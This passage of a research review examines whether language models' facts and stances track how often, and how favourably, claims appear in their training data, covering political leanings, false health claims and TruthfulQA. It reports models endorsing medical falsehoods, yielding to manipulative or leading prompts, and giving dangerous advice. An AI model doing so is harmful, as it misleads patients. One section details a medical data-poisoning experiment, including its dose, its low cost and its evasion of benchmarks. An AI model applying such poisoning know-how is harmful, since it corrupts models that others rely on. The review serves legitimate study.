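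Larger versions of LLaMA could interpret rarer abbreviations. About 840 documents used "AMA" to mean "advanced maternal age". The versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters never got it right, but the 33-billion version did 77% of the time and the 65-billion version 94%. Accuracy did not always rise with frequency. LLaMA 7B was right 60% of the time about a meaning of "PAC" that appeared in only 25 documents, but 28% of the time about "OP" for "operative", which appeared in about 168,000. Some snippets reveal the meaning, which may explain part of the success with rare terms.

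Jia and colleagues therefore wrote a second test of 100 questions with minimal context. One was about "AVSS", short for "afebrile, vital signs stable". It appears 10,766 times in a collection of hospital discharge notes, but only about 12 documents in Dolma use it in this sense. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data is not public, answered the question correctly. Across all 100 terms, frequency in the hospital notes had a correlation of only 0.15 with frequency in Dolma, so how common something is in the world can be a poor guide to how often a model has read about it.

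### Thresholds and ceilings

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a model's accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of a fact's frequency only in the middle of the range. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of invented people into ordinary web text. When biographies of 320,000 people made up 25% of the text or less, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them. Above 30%, its accuracy began to rise steadily. A larger model, trained on four times as many biographies, went from almost zero accuracy at 30% to about 80% at 40%.

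Even at these shares, each person's biography was a tiny part of the text, about one part in 1.6 million at a share of 20%. Longer training hardly helped at that share. The small model's accuracy was still near zero after it had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues explain this by the limited capacity of a model. Training reduces the total prediction error, and a small model can reduce it most by using its capacity for patterns that recur throughout the web text. Storing a biography reduces the error by more only if the biography is frequent enough. They predicted that the minimum frequency would fall as models grew, and found

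minimum frequency ∝ 1 / (model size)^1.15

A model ten times as large could therefore learn facts that appear about one-fourteenth as often. They found a similar pattern in three families of publicly released models, using Wikipedia page views as a substitute for frequency.

Average accuracy on trivia can climb smoothly even if each fact has its own threshold, because more facts pass theirs as the number of documents about them rises. The thresholds also suggest that a fact's share of the corpus can matter, as well as the number of documents about it. Three hundred documents about a root extract might be enough in a small corpus to teach a model the claim, but too few in a much larger one unless the model is larger too.

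Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted size and frequency into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored the references from 0 to 1 according to whether they were real, accurate and relevant. They couldn't search the models' training data, so they used the number of scholarly works on each topic instead. For 16 models with known sizes, the best fit was

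score = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = 1.48 log₁₀(P) + 0.46 log₁₀(S) − 5.19

P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. The curve is flat at the bottom, rises through the middle and flattens again near the top. An increase from 1,000 works to 10,000 raises the predicted score from 0.02 to 0.03 for a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 0.25 to 0.35 for a model with 70 billion.

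The formula explains 60% of the variation in scores. Model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18%. But part of the frequency effect may come from the task. A model asked about climate change can name any of about 1.2 million works, while one asked about preventing school dropout in rural areas has only 32 to choose from. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mixes how often a topic comes up with how many facts it contains. Their finding that the larger model could recall more obscure work is less affected by this problem. Among the real papers that models named, the median had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters.

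Frequency matters less in the strongest models. Across all 24 topics, the scores of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a known size, had a correlation of only 0.02 with frequency, even though it scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to the model's high scores on nearly every topic. The relationship between frequency and knowledge still holds, but in these models it may be visible only for very obscure facts. Claims famous enough to have both promoters and debunkers are unlikely to be that obscure.

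### Why a stance is different from a fact

Most questions in these studies have one right answer, and few documents argue for another. In their theory, Gu and colleagues define a fact as a set of contexts that all lead to the same answer. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models on Wikipedia partly because it contains little contradictory information. When nearly every document agrees, the support ratio is close to 100% for every fact, so only the count can vary.

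With a disputed claim, the count and the support ratio can move in opposite directions. Another thousand rebuttals of the claim about the famous supplement would make a model more familiar with it but probably less likely to endorse it. When Jia and colleagues tested disputed health claims after abbreviations, the models' answers correlated better with the support ratio than with the count, though both correlations were weak.

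The closest these studies come to competing answers is abbreviations such as "DC", which can mean "discharge" or "direct current". The rest of the clinical note shows which meaning is right, but a neutral question about a disputed claim contains no similar clue about which side the model should take.

Knowing a view is also different from voicing it. A historian can explain an extremist ideology in detail without ever recommending it. For a model, one can write this as

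chance of voicing a stance = chance of having learned it × chance of voicing it once learned

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of having learned the claim about the supplement and a 45% chance of having learned the one about the root extract, because the supplement has far more documents. Suppose also that it voices a learned claim at a rate equal to the support ratio, which is 0.31 for the supplement and 0.67 for the root extract. A neutral question would then elicit support for the supplement 29% of the time (0.95 × 0.31) and for the root extract 30% of the time (0.45 × 0.67). A researcher would find almost no difference between the two claims, even though both the document count and the support ratio affected the result.

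If a prompt instead asks the model to play a believer, the second factor might rise to nearly 100% for both claims. The rates would then be about 95% and 45%, so the claim with more documents would be much easier to elicit. Post-training could lower the second factor without changing the first.

Frequency might also affect how easily a prompt can change a model's answer. Gottesman and colleagues put altered versions of facts into prompts and found that models' answers were harder to change when the people or things involved had appeared together more often in the training data. They tested only facts, on models with at most a billion parameters. If the result extends to stances, a stance that appears often in training data would be harder to change with a prompt, as well as easier to elicit.

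## Do political stances in models follow the balance in their training text?

Politics is a better test than trivia of whether a model's stances follow its training text, because the support ratio varies by policy. Research so far has covered only mainstream stances, such as support for a larger welfare state, and has measured the stances models take by default rather than those a persona or a persistent user could elicit. The results may not extend to harmful stances, which are usually much rarer in the training text and which developers often train models not to express.

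### Eight policy issues

Ceron and colleagues compared their balance scores for eight policy issues with models' answers to the statements from voting advice websites. The revised version of their study covers three model families and six datasets, including pretraining corpora and OLMo's post-training data.

The correlation averaged 0.88 across the pairs of models and datasets. It was 0.92 for OLMo 3's base model and Dolma, but with only eight issues, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.62 to 0.99. For Pythia it was 0.66, below the threshold of about 0.71 for statistical significance with eight points. Pythia also gave invalid answers, which makes its stances harder to measure.

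Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.66 to 6.3. Classification errors probably didn't create this gap, since the classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in tests. As another check, the researchers counted documents from known news outlets. In RefinedWeb, a large web corpus, left-leaning outlets supplied 1.34% of the documents and right-leaning outlets 0.22%. However, the list contained 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, which weakens this check.

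The table shows how many sampled documents supported each policy and how many opposed it, in the Pile and in the version of Dolma used to train OLMo 2. The balance scores are calculated from these counts.

| Policy | Dolma: support / oppose | Dolma balance | Pile: support / oppose | Pile balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 1,513 / 376 | +0.60 | 1,061 / 313 | +0.54 |
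| Liberal society | 4,219 / 1,137 | +0.58 | 2,697 / 887 | +0.51 |
| Expanded welfare state | 1,427 / 438 | +0.53 | 971 / 447 | +0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 859 / 534 | +0.23 | 792 / 559 | +0.17 |
| Law and order | 1,310 / 1,774 | −0.15 | 1,140 / 1,568 | −0.16 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 413 / 588 | −0.17 | 459 / 533 | −0.07 |
| Liberal economic policy | 681 / 2,134 | −0.52 | 611 / 1,680 | −0.47 |
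| Restrictive financial policy | 363 / 1,289 | −0.56 | 378 / 1,046 | −0.47 |

The study correlates models' stances with the balance, not with the number of supporting documents, but the counts allow a rough comparison. OLMo 2's answers favoured an open foreign policy and were neutral on law and order. The balance scores predict this order, but the counts predict the reverse, because more documents in Dolma support law and order (1,310) than an open foreign policy (859). This is only one pair of issues, but it suggests that balance better predicts default stances when both sides have plenty of documents.

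### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, compared models' stances with both public opinion and training data. They used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. For each case, political scientists had already asked at least 1,500 Americans whether they agreed with the ruling. Xu and colleagues asked eight models the same survey questions, using six versions of each prompt and five samples per version.

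To measure stance in the text, they searched five corpora for keywords from each case and the names of its parties. For a case about methods of execution, the keywords included "lethal injection" and "capital punishment". Llama 3 70B then rated each document from 1 (strongly against the Court's decision) to 5 (strongly supportive). In Dolma, the search found between 57 and 2,005 documents per case, and the average rating ranged from 1.46 to 4.87. On a sample of 60 documents, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's.

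The answers of two post-trained versions of OLMo correlated with the average stance of their training text, Dolma, at 0.57 and 0.63. With 32 cases, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.28 to 0.77 and 0.36 to 0.80, so the correlations are unlikely to be due to chance. But the average stance accounts for only about 32% to 40% of the variation in the models' answers. Most models' answers did not correlate significantly with those of the people surveyed. The exceptions were Llama 3 70B and T0, an older model.

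A higher correlation with the corpus than with people doesn't by itself show that a model is closer to the corpus. Both correlations use the same model and the same 32 cases, so they share some of their random error. How much they share depends on how closely the corpus and the people agree with each other. Xu and colleagues used the Williams test, which takes this into account. Let r_MC be the correlation between model and corpus, r_MH between model and humans, and r_CH between corpus and humans. For n cases,

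t = (r_MC − r_MH) × √[(n − 1)(1 + r_CH) / D]

D = 2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (r_MC + r_MH)² × (1 − r_CH)³ / 4

K = 1 − r_MC² − r_MH² − r_CH² + 2 × r_MC × r_MH × r_CH

The formula in their paper has r_MC in place of r_CH in the first line, apparently by mistake.

Suppose a model's stances correlate at 0.60 with those in a corpus and at 0.30 with the public's. Whether that difference is statistically significant depends on how strongly the corpus and the public correlate with each other. With 32 cases, t has to exceed about 2.05. If the corpus and the public correlate at only 0.2, t is 1.58 and the difference could be due to chance. If they correlate at 0.8, t is 3.44 and the difference is significant, because random error would rarely produce so large a gap between the model's correlations with two such similar sets of stances.

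The test showed that GPT-4o and both versions of OLMo were significantly closer to Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR (another web corpus) than to the people surveyed. Llama 3 70B correlated more strongly with RedPajama (0.53) than with Democrats (0.48), but the difference was not significant.

### Corpora that agree with one another

GPT-4o's answers correlated with three public corpora, although OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data. As with medical abbreviations, the problem is that a model that matches one web corpus will also match similar ones.

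For example, suppose corpora A and B have these balance scores on four issues, and a developer trains a model on corpus A alone:

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Corpus B | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Model trained on A | +0.8 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.7 |

The model correlates at 0.97 with both corpus A and corpus B, even though corpus B was not used to train it. A researcher who had only corpus B might conclude from the correlation that its documents had shaped the model.

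Real corpora are almost as similar. Ceron and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.96 between the balance scores of four pretraining corpora, and 0.997 between RefinedWeb and the Pile. When two corpora agree this closely, arithmetic limits how differently a model can relate to them:

r_MB ≥ r_MA × r_AB − √[(1 − r_MA²)(1 − r_AB²)]

If a model correlates at 0.92 with its own corpus A, and A correlates at 0.96 with corpus B, the model must correlate with B at 0.77 or more. With eight issues, even a sizeable difference between the model's correlations with A and B would be hard to establish. If the correlation with B were 0.85, the Williams test would give a t of about 1.5, below the 2.57 needed for significance.

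Political opinions also tend to be correlated, so eight issues provide less evidence than eight independent tests would. Ceron and colleagues classify the four policies with positive balance scores in Dolma and the Pile as left-wing, and the four with negative scores as right-wing. A model that scored +0.5 on every left-wing policy and −0.5 on every right-wing one would correlate at 0.93 with Dolma and 0.90 with the Pile, even though its stances would reflect nothing about the corpora beyond their general leaning. A model would match a corpus's direction on all eight issues by chance once in 256 times if the issues were independent, but half the time if all its stances followed from a single leaning to the left or right.

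The court cases provide better evidence that the link between training text and stance is more specific than a shared left-wing lean. OLMo's answers were significantly closer to the views in Dolma, its training data, than to those of Democrats, with whom a model that was simply left-wing should agree.

Models from different developers also resemble one another in their political stances. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, and all nine leaned the same way on eight of them. If each model had picked a side by coin toss, all nine would have agreed on about one issue in 256. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that every model it tested leaned left, and suggested that the models were trained on similar text. However, similarities in how developers trained their assistants could produce the same pattern.

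Comparing models is more informative when their corpora differ. On the court cases, C4 and the Pile agreed less with the other three corpora. T0, whose training data resembled C4, correlated more strongly with C4 than with any other corpus, but not significantly. The multilingual model BLOOMZ showed no significant correlation with OSCAR, even though its training data included similar text. Xu and colleagues suggest that text in other languages may have shaped its answers. The evidence that models follow their own corpus is therefore weakest in the cases that would test it best. Comparing languages may give a sharper contrast, as in research on Chinese state media.

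*From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a third correlational study, examined 15 political topics in C4 and found that the corpus leaned left on social topics such as abortion and gender equality but was fairly balanced on economic ones. In Dolma and the Pile, by contrast, about three documents opposed liberal economic policy for every one that supported it. The studies defined their topics differently, which may explain the disagreement.

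According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the C4 study, corpus stance correlated with Llama 3.2 3B's answers at 0.56 and with Gemma 3 4B's at 0.40. Only the first correlation is statistically significant. Gemma matched the direction of the corpus on 12 of the 15 topics, but C4 leaned towards support on 12 topics, so a model that supported everything would have matched it equally often.

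### When a language model labels the text

These studies use language models to label the documents, which could itself create a correlation between the measured balance of the corpus and the stances of the models tested. Suppose 40 documents support a policy, 40 oppose it and 20 are ambiguous. The true balance is 0. If the labelling model is biased towards the policy and labels the ambiguous documents as support, the measured balance becomes +0.20. Other language models with the same bias will then appear to follow the corpus.

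Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, found that language models rated a political statement differently depending on the party named alongside it. People in the experiment they replicated showed this bias only for extreme parties, but the models also showed it for centre-left and centre-right parties. You et al. tried to reduce the problem by having the labelling model rate each document from several political perspectives. The OwnYourAI summary describes an editorial on tax reform that scored −0.8 for support of tax increases from one perspective and +0.5 from another.

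Shared leanings are unlikely to explain all of the results, though. Xu and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to rate the documents and also tested it. If its leanings had determined the ratings, its answers should have matched the corpora better than any other model's. But its answers correlated with RedPajama at 0.53, which is lower than the correlation between either version of OLMo and Dolma.

### Pretraining or post-training?

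The two main studies disagree about whether models' stances follow the balance of stances in post-training data. Ceron and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96, while Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation. However, Xu and colleagues had much less data. Only 15 of their 32 cases had any relevant documents in the example answers used to train OLMo, and only 10 had any in the comparisons between better and worse answers. With 10 cases, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a link as strong as the one with Dolma.

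The correlation of 0.96 doesn't show that post-training caused the stances either. The balance scores of the comparison data correlate at 0.99 with those of Dolma, in the counts that Ceron and colleagues published for OLMo 2. A model that took its stances entirely from one of these datasets would therefore match the other almost as well. The comparison data is more one-sided, with 1,312 documents in favour of expanded environmental protection and 73 against, a balance of +0.89 compared with +0.60 in Dolma. But the correlation doesn't reflect this difference, because doubling every score in a dataset would leave the correlation unchanged.

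Testing the same model before and after post-training is more informative. In the first version of their study, Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 2's base model leaned the same way as the assistants built from it, though slightly less strongly on most issues. They concluded that political leanings probably form during pretraining. They could not tell whether post-training strengthened these leanings or just made the answers more consistent.

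Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached the opposite conclusion about geopolitics. They tested seven pairs of base models and assistants on short scenarios, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral between countries. Post-training changed Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 the most, moving its odds of favouring China from roughly even to about 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs, post-training shifted answers about China in the direction expected from the developer's home country, although with so few pairs this could be chance (p = 0.125).

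Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the base models may have had preferences that a forced choice between two letters failed to elicit. They also didn't measure the balance of the training text, so a neutral answer could match a neutral corpus. Their result is still good evidence that post-training can introduce a strong stance that a base model doesn't show by default. Both findings may be right if pretraining contributes more to a model's stance on issues that people argue about constantly online, such as welfare and climate policy, than on invented disputes between countries.

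### An early experiment with partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on partisan text. They built six corpora of similar size from left-wing, centrist and right-wing text, three from news outlets and three from Reddit. They measured the models' stances with the political compass test, which turns responses to 62 statements into an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to 10.

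The models generally moved toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The most striking change came from left-wing Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). But most shifts were small. RoBERTa's social score moved by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit and 0.64 after training on news.

Training RoBERTa on more partisan text and for more passes through it did not push the model to the political extremes. Feng and colleagues suggest that the original pretraining is hard to override, perhaps because the added corpora were small in comparison. Another possibility is that even partisan articles rarely take a position on the particular statements in the test.

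Xu and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that post-training changes political stances only slightly. This reading is doubtful because Feng and colleagues trained the models on more news and forum text, not on example answers or human preferences. The experiment does show that the political content of training text can change a model's stance, at least in small models. It provides no direct evidence about hateful stances, because Feng and colleagues used a classifier to remove hateful posts and articles before training.

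## Do models repeat health falsehoods that their training text supports?

Jia and colleagues compared how well corpora supported 12 false health claims with how often models endorsed them. Because such claims can hurt people who act on them, this is a closer test for harmful stances than the research on mainstream politics.

### Twelve claims in three corpora

The study covered four general-purpose models. Three have public pretraining corpora: Alpaca 7B (RedPajama), OLMo Instruct 7B (Dolma) and Flan T5 11B (C4). The pretraining corpus of the fourth, LLaMA 3.1 Instruct 8B, is not public.

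The table lists the claims by keyword pair. The numbers of opposing documents are rough figures calculated from the other two Dolma columns. The table has no C4 figures for two of the claims because C4 predates COVID. Gerson therapy is a strict diet promoted as a cancer treatment, and MMS is a bleach solution sold as a cure-all.

| Claim | Dolma support ratio | Dolma supporting documents | Dolma opposing documents | C4 support ratio | RedPajama support ratio |
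|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy and arthritis | 66% | 330 | 170 | 95% | 54% |
| Fluoride and cancer | 61% | 5,000 | 3,200 | 75% | 56% |
| Gerson therapy and cancer | 52% | 7,200 | 6,600 | 50% | 57% |
| Antiperspirant and breast cancer | 43% | 1,800 | 2,400 | 54% | 47% |
| Vaccines and autism | 31% | 46,000 | 100,000 | 44% | 25% |
| Ivermectin and COVID | 30% | 27,000 | 63,000 | – | 35% |
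| Masks and oxygenation | 29% | 390 | 950 | 0% | 33% |
| Chelation and autism | 23% | 990 | 3,300 | 44% | 24% |
| Chelation and cancer | 20% | 780 | 3,100 | 19% | 0% |
| 5G and COVID | 13% | 7,000 | 47,000 | – | 4% |
| MMS and autism | 6% | 120 | 1,900 | 58% | 5% |
| Vaccines and microchips | 4% | 330 | 7,900 | 4% | 10% |

Models supported false health claims in 10% of their answers to direct questions and 31% of their answers to leading questions, which presupposed the claim. Denials fell from 85% to 54%. These percentages are consistent with 48 answers to each type of question, one per model and claim, so support probably rose from 5 answers to 15. Leading questions clearly elicited more support, but the size of the increase is uncertain. If the answers were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 5 to 37 percentage points. Models with additional medical training were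 not reliably safer, supporting 17% of claims when asked directly and 27% when asked leading questions.

Fluoride and magnet therapy had the highest support ratios when averaged across the corpora, and none of the three models with public corpora denied either claim. Magnet therapy should have been one of the hardest claims to elicit if the number of supporting documents determined what models endorse. Dolma contains about 140 times as many documents supporting a link between vaccines and autism as documents supporting magnet therapy, but documents opposing the vaccine claim outnumber those supporting it by more than two to one.

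However, the claims also differ in other ways. Magnet therapy for arthritis sounds more plausible than microchips in vaccines. All of these models had undergone post-training, and developers are more likely to have included corrections of famous vaccine myths in it than corrections of claims about magnet therapy. Either difference could produce the same pattern even if the support ratio had no effect.

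A leading question can elicit a claim that the corpus barely contains, so a rare claim isn't necessarily hard to elicit. When asked "How do vaccines contain microchips?", Flan T5 gave a technical-sounding false explanation, although Jia and colleagues estimated that only one document in C4 supported the claim. Flan T5 probably took the claim from the question and made up the explanation.

### How much can 12 claims establish?

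To compare claims, Jia and colleagues scored each answer 0 if it denied the claim, 1 if it was neutral and 2 if it supported the claim, then added each claim's scores for the two types of question. These totals had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the support ratio and −0.20 with the number of supporting documents. The researchers concluded that the ratio was the more reliable indicator.

Twelve claims are too few to establish this. A standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation r is to convert it to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly normal:

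z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

standard error of z = 1 / √(n − 3)

For r = 0.28, z is 0.288. With 12 claims, the standard error is 1/√9, or 0.333. The 95% interval for z is therefore 0.288 ± 1.96 × 0.333, or −0.366 to 0.941. Converting the ends back into correlations gives −0.35 to 0.74. The same calculation for the document count gives −0.69 to 0.42. The method is approximate for rank correlations, and a better approximation would make the intervals slightly wider.

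The data are therefore compatible with a strong positive link between the support ratio and endorsement, no link or a moderate negative one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / 0.310]² + 3 ≈ 85 claims

Here 0.310 is the value of z for a correlation of 0.3, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection. With 12 claims, the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 is only about 15%. The true correlation would have to be about 0.73 for a study of this size to detect it 80% of the time.

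The difference between the two correlations is not significant either. In Dolma, the support ratios and document counts in the table have a rank correlation of 0.37. With all three correlations as inputs, the Williams test used in the Supreme Court study gives a t of about 1.4, below the 2.26 needed for significance. If the true correlations were the same as the observed ones, a test with about 40 claims would have an 80% chance of showing that the ratio is the better predictor.

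The contrast also depends heavily on magnet therapy, the claim with the highest support ratio in Dolma and one of the lowest counts. Without that claim, the correlation between ratio and count rises from 0.37 to 0.64, so their effects would be harder to separate.

Jia and colleagues also split the twelve claims into halves by support ratio. OLMo averaged 0.33 on the lower half and 0.67 on the upper half. Those are totals of 2 and 4 points, a difference of one supportive answer. Alpaca averaged 0.5 and 1.5, a difference of three supportive answers. When they split the claims by number of supporting documents instead, OLMo averaged the same on both halves, and Alpaca averaged higher on the claims with fewer documents.

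One author scored all the answers by hand, so it is unclear how often another reader would have disagreed. For OLMo, rescoring one answer from supportive to denial could erase the difference between the halves. More samples and wordings would make each claim's score more reliable but would not add more claims.

All four models are also small, with 7 to 11 billion parameters, and three of them are old. The research on trivia and clinical abbreviations found that larger models learn rarer facts, so they may know many more of the rebuttals. The same study could produce different results on current models even if they were trained on the same text.

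### Where the supporting documents come from

Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the sources of Dolma documents that supported disputed claims, using each page's URL and first 5,000 characters. Most came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and few from research publications, clinician forums or medical encyclopedias. For clinical abbreviations, by contrast, research publications were the most common source.

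Filtering out commercial sites and blogs might lower the support ratio, but the effect depends on how many rebuttals come from the same kinds of sites, which the source analysis did not cover. Suppose a filter removes 70% of the Dolma documents that link vaccines to autism and 20% of those that reject the link. About 13,800 supporting and 80,000 opposing documents would remain, and the support ratio would fall from 31% to about 15%. If the filter removed 70% of both, the ratio would stay at 31%, and filtering would help only if the number of documents matters.

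A filter for medical relevance or quality may not solve the problem either. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes a method for extracting medical text from web corpora, where such text is a small share of the documents and is diluted by commercial pages. An automatic classifier reduced each source to less than a tenth of its original size. The method then scores documents on qualities such as educational value and density of medical terms. A well-written page promoting a false cure could score well on both.

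Anecdotes can also contradict true claims. Jia and colleagues found that 17% of the Dolma documents taking a side opposed the statement that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is safe and effective at preventing measles. This opposition came from stories about personal experiences. A researcher who studied only false claims would miss this kind of harmful text.

### Putting misinformation into the training text

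An experiment can avoid the problem that famous claims differ from obscure ones. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025, *Nature Medicine*) put medical misinformation into the Pile and trained models on the altered text. TechSpot reports that they chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contained over 14 million references to these topics, in about 4.5% of its documents. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write convincing false articles, then replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields with them.

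The resulting models produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful content about medical topics that the researchers had not targeted. If false text about one treatment makes a model less reliable about others, a claim's own document count can't fully predict how easily a model will endorse it. This spillover would weaken correlations in studies like the one on 12 claims.

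The researchers then reduced the misinformation to 0.001% of all the training data, and more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information, according to TechSpot. A review article, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports that this amount increased harmful completions by 4.8%. The increase is more useful because a model trained on the original Pile would also have given some wrong answers. Scores on standard medical benchmarks did not show the problem, and neither prompt engineering nor further training on instructions fixed it.

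To reach the same dose in the 2 trillion tokens used to train the largest Llama 2 model, an attacker would need 40,000 articles of about 500 tokens each, which the researchers estimated would cost less than $100 to generate. The version of Dolma used for OLMo has 2.3 trillion tokens and about 46,000 documents that link vaccines to autism. If those documents also averaged 500 tokens, they would make up 0.001% of the corpus, so the dose is realistic for a famous false claim. However, GPT-3.5 wrote the planted articles to be persuasive, while web pages vary widely in quality.

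The experiment is good evidence that misinformation in pretraining data causes models to make more false medical statements. It can't show whether the number of supporting documents or the support ratio was responsible, because replacing ordinary text on a topic with false text can raise both. Other dose experiments, discussed later, separate the two more clearly.

### Do larger models imitate more falsehoods?

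*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) made widely known the idea that models pick up popular misconceptions from their training text. The benchmark has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, on subjects including health, law and conspiracies. The paper defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer with a high likelihood under the model's training distribution. The largest version of GPT-3 answered truthfully 58% of the time with its best prompt, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

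Larger models were generally less truthful. For example, the researchers asked versions of GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version's answer was that a mirror is glass that reflects light, while the largest version's was that you will have seven years of bad luck. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The frequency-copying model would predict this if the false answer dominates the relevant text, since a larger model can match that text more closely.

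Larger models scored lower on truthfulness partly because the scoring counted "No comment" and irrelevant true statements as truthful, and smaller models gave fewer informative answers. Lin and colleagues had also discarded many questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which made that model look worse. But GPT-Neo/J, which they hadn't used to select questions, showed the same trend. Larger models also did worse when they had to choose between supplied answers and couldn't avoid the question.

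To check whether the form of the questions was to blame, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions, which suggests that the misconceptions themselves were the problem. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) later classified the trend as unwanted imitation of training text. However, the benchmark did not include counts of how often each falsehood appeared in a corpus, so it provides indirect evidence that models imitate common falsehoods but does not show that they repeat the more common ones more often.

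The trend has since reversed. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the highest-scoring models are now often the most capable. They attribute part of this to post-training that targets truthfulness, possibly using TruthfulQA as a guide. Scores also seem to improve with size among recent base models, although they were unsure whether this holds when models write their own answers.

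Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared 63 base models from 16 families. In most families, TruthfulQA scores fell with model size up to a point, then rose. The estimated turning point ranged from 0.12 billion parameters for OPT to 7 billion for Falcon. For Pythia it was 3.5 billion, but the 95% interval, 2.9 to 13.4 billion, extends beyond the family's largest model. Across all eight Pythia models, truthfulness had a correlation of −0.989 with scores on a reasoning benchmark, which suggests that truthfulness recovered little, if at all, in the largest models.

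The Pythia models all learned from the same text, so the fall in their scores shows that a model's size can change how often it repeats falsehoods even when prevalence stays the same. Training data may matter too, since the scores of Phi and Qwen3, which Amin describes as trained on curated data, didn't fall at any size tested. But Qwen3's developers changed more than the selection of data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curation.

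Current assistants are much more truthful than GPT-3 was. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave answers that were both truthful and informative to 61% of the questions, compared with 21% for the best GPT-3 setup in 2021. A language model judged the newer answers while people judged the older ones, so the size of the improvement is approximate.

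Post-training also seems to help larger models give the true answers they have learned. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measured how often manipulative prompts made models switch to a false answer. Larger models switched less often among post-trained models, but size made no clear difference among base models, even though the larger base model retained a stronger preference for the true answer in 81% of pairwise comparisons.

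### False premises in newer models

Newer models score higher on popular misconceptions but may still accept other false premises. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,103 questions from a Reddit forum, each with a patient's assumption that verified clinicians had corrected. In one example, a person with diabetes and a red, injured toe asks how to remove a splinter. A clinician would send the patient for urgent care rather than explain how to remove it.

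They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and three models with downloadable weights. For each reply, they recorded whether the model corrected the false assumption and whether it answered the original question anyway. The models often did both. GPT-5, for instance, warned the patient not to remove the splinter if the toe was red, then gave steps for removing it. An elicitation rate that counted any correction as a denial would leave out the dangerous advice in such replies.

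These failures probably have little to do with how often a falsehood appears in training text. Many of the mistaken assumptions concern one patient's symptoms or readings, such as a resting heart rate of 20 beats per minute recorded by a smart ring. As with Flan T5 and the microchips, the model may be following the user's premise rather than repeating a falsehood from its training text.

A larger study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, put false medical statements directly into prompts for 20 models (Reuters, *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate*, 2026). According to Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*, the models accepted the false information in about 32% of cases overall. The rate was almost 47% for false information in realistic hospital discharge notes and 9% for myths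 taken from Reddit.

This difference could mean that models are less likely to accept a falsehood when their training text includes rebuttals of it. People have often debunked the myths that circulate on Reddit, but nobody has rebutted an error invented for a hospital note. The two sets of prompts also differed in tone, however, and models may accept claims more readily when they are written in clinical language. Putting the same myths into both formats would separate the two explanations.

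## How much extremist text do models read, and does it surface?

Support for an extremist ideology is more clearly harmful than any view on welfare policy, but research on extremist text has not yet connected how common a stance is in training data with how easily a model can be led to express it. Some researchers have counted extremist documents in a corpus without testing a model, and others have varied the amount of hateful text in training without counting stances.

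### One document in 2,000

Countries and researchers disagree about what extremism is, so Nikolaev and Mattheis used three definitions to search their sample of 200,000 Dolma documents:

- The British government's definition covers promoting an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's rights, overturn liberal democracy or make either easier.
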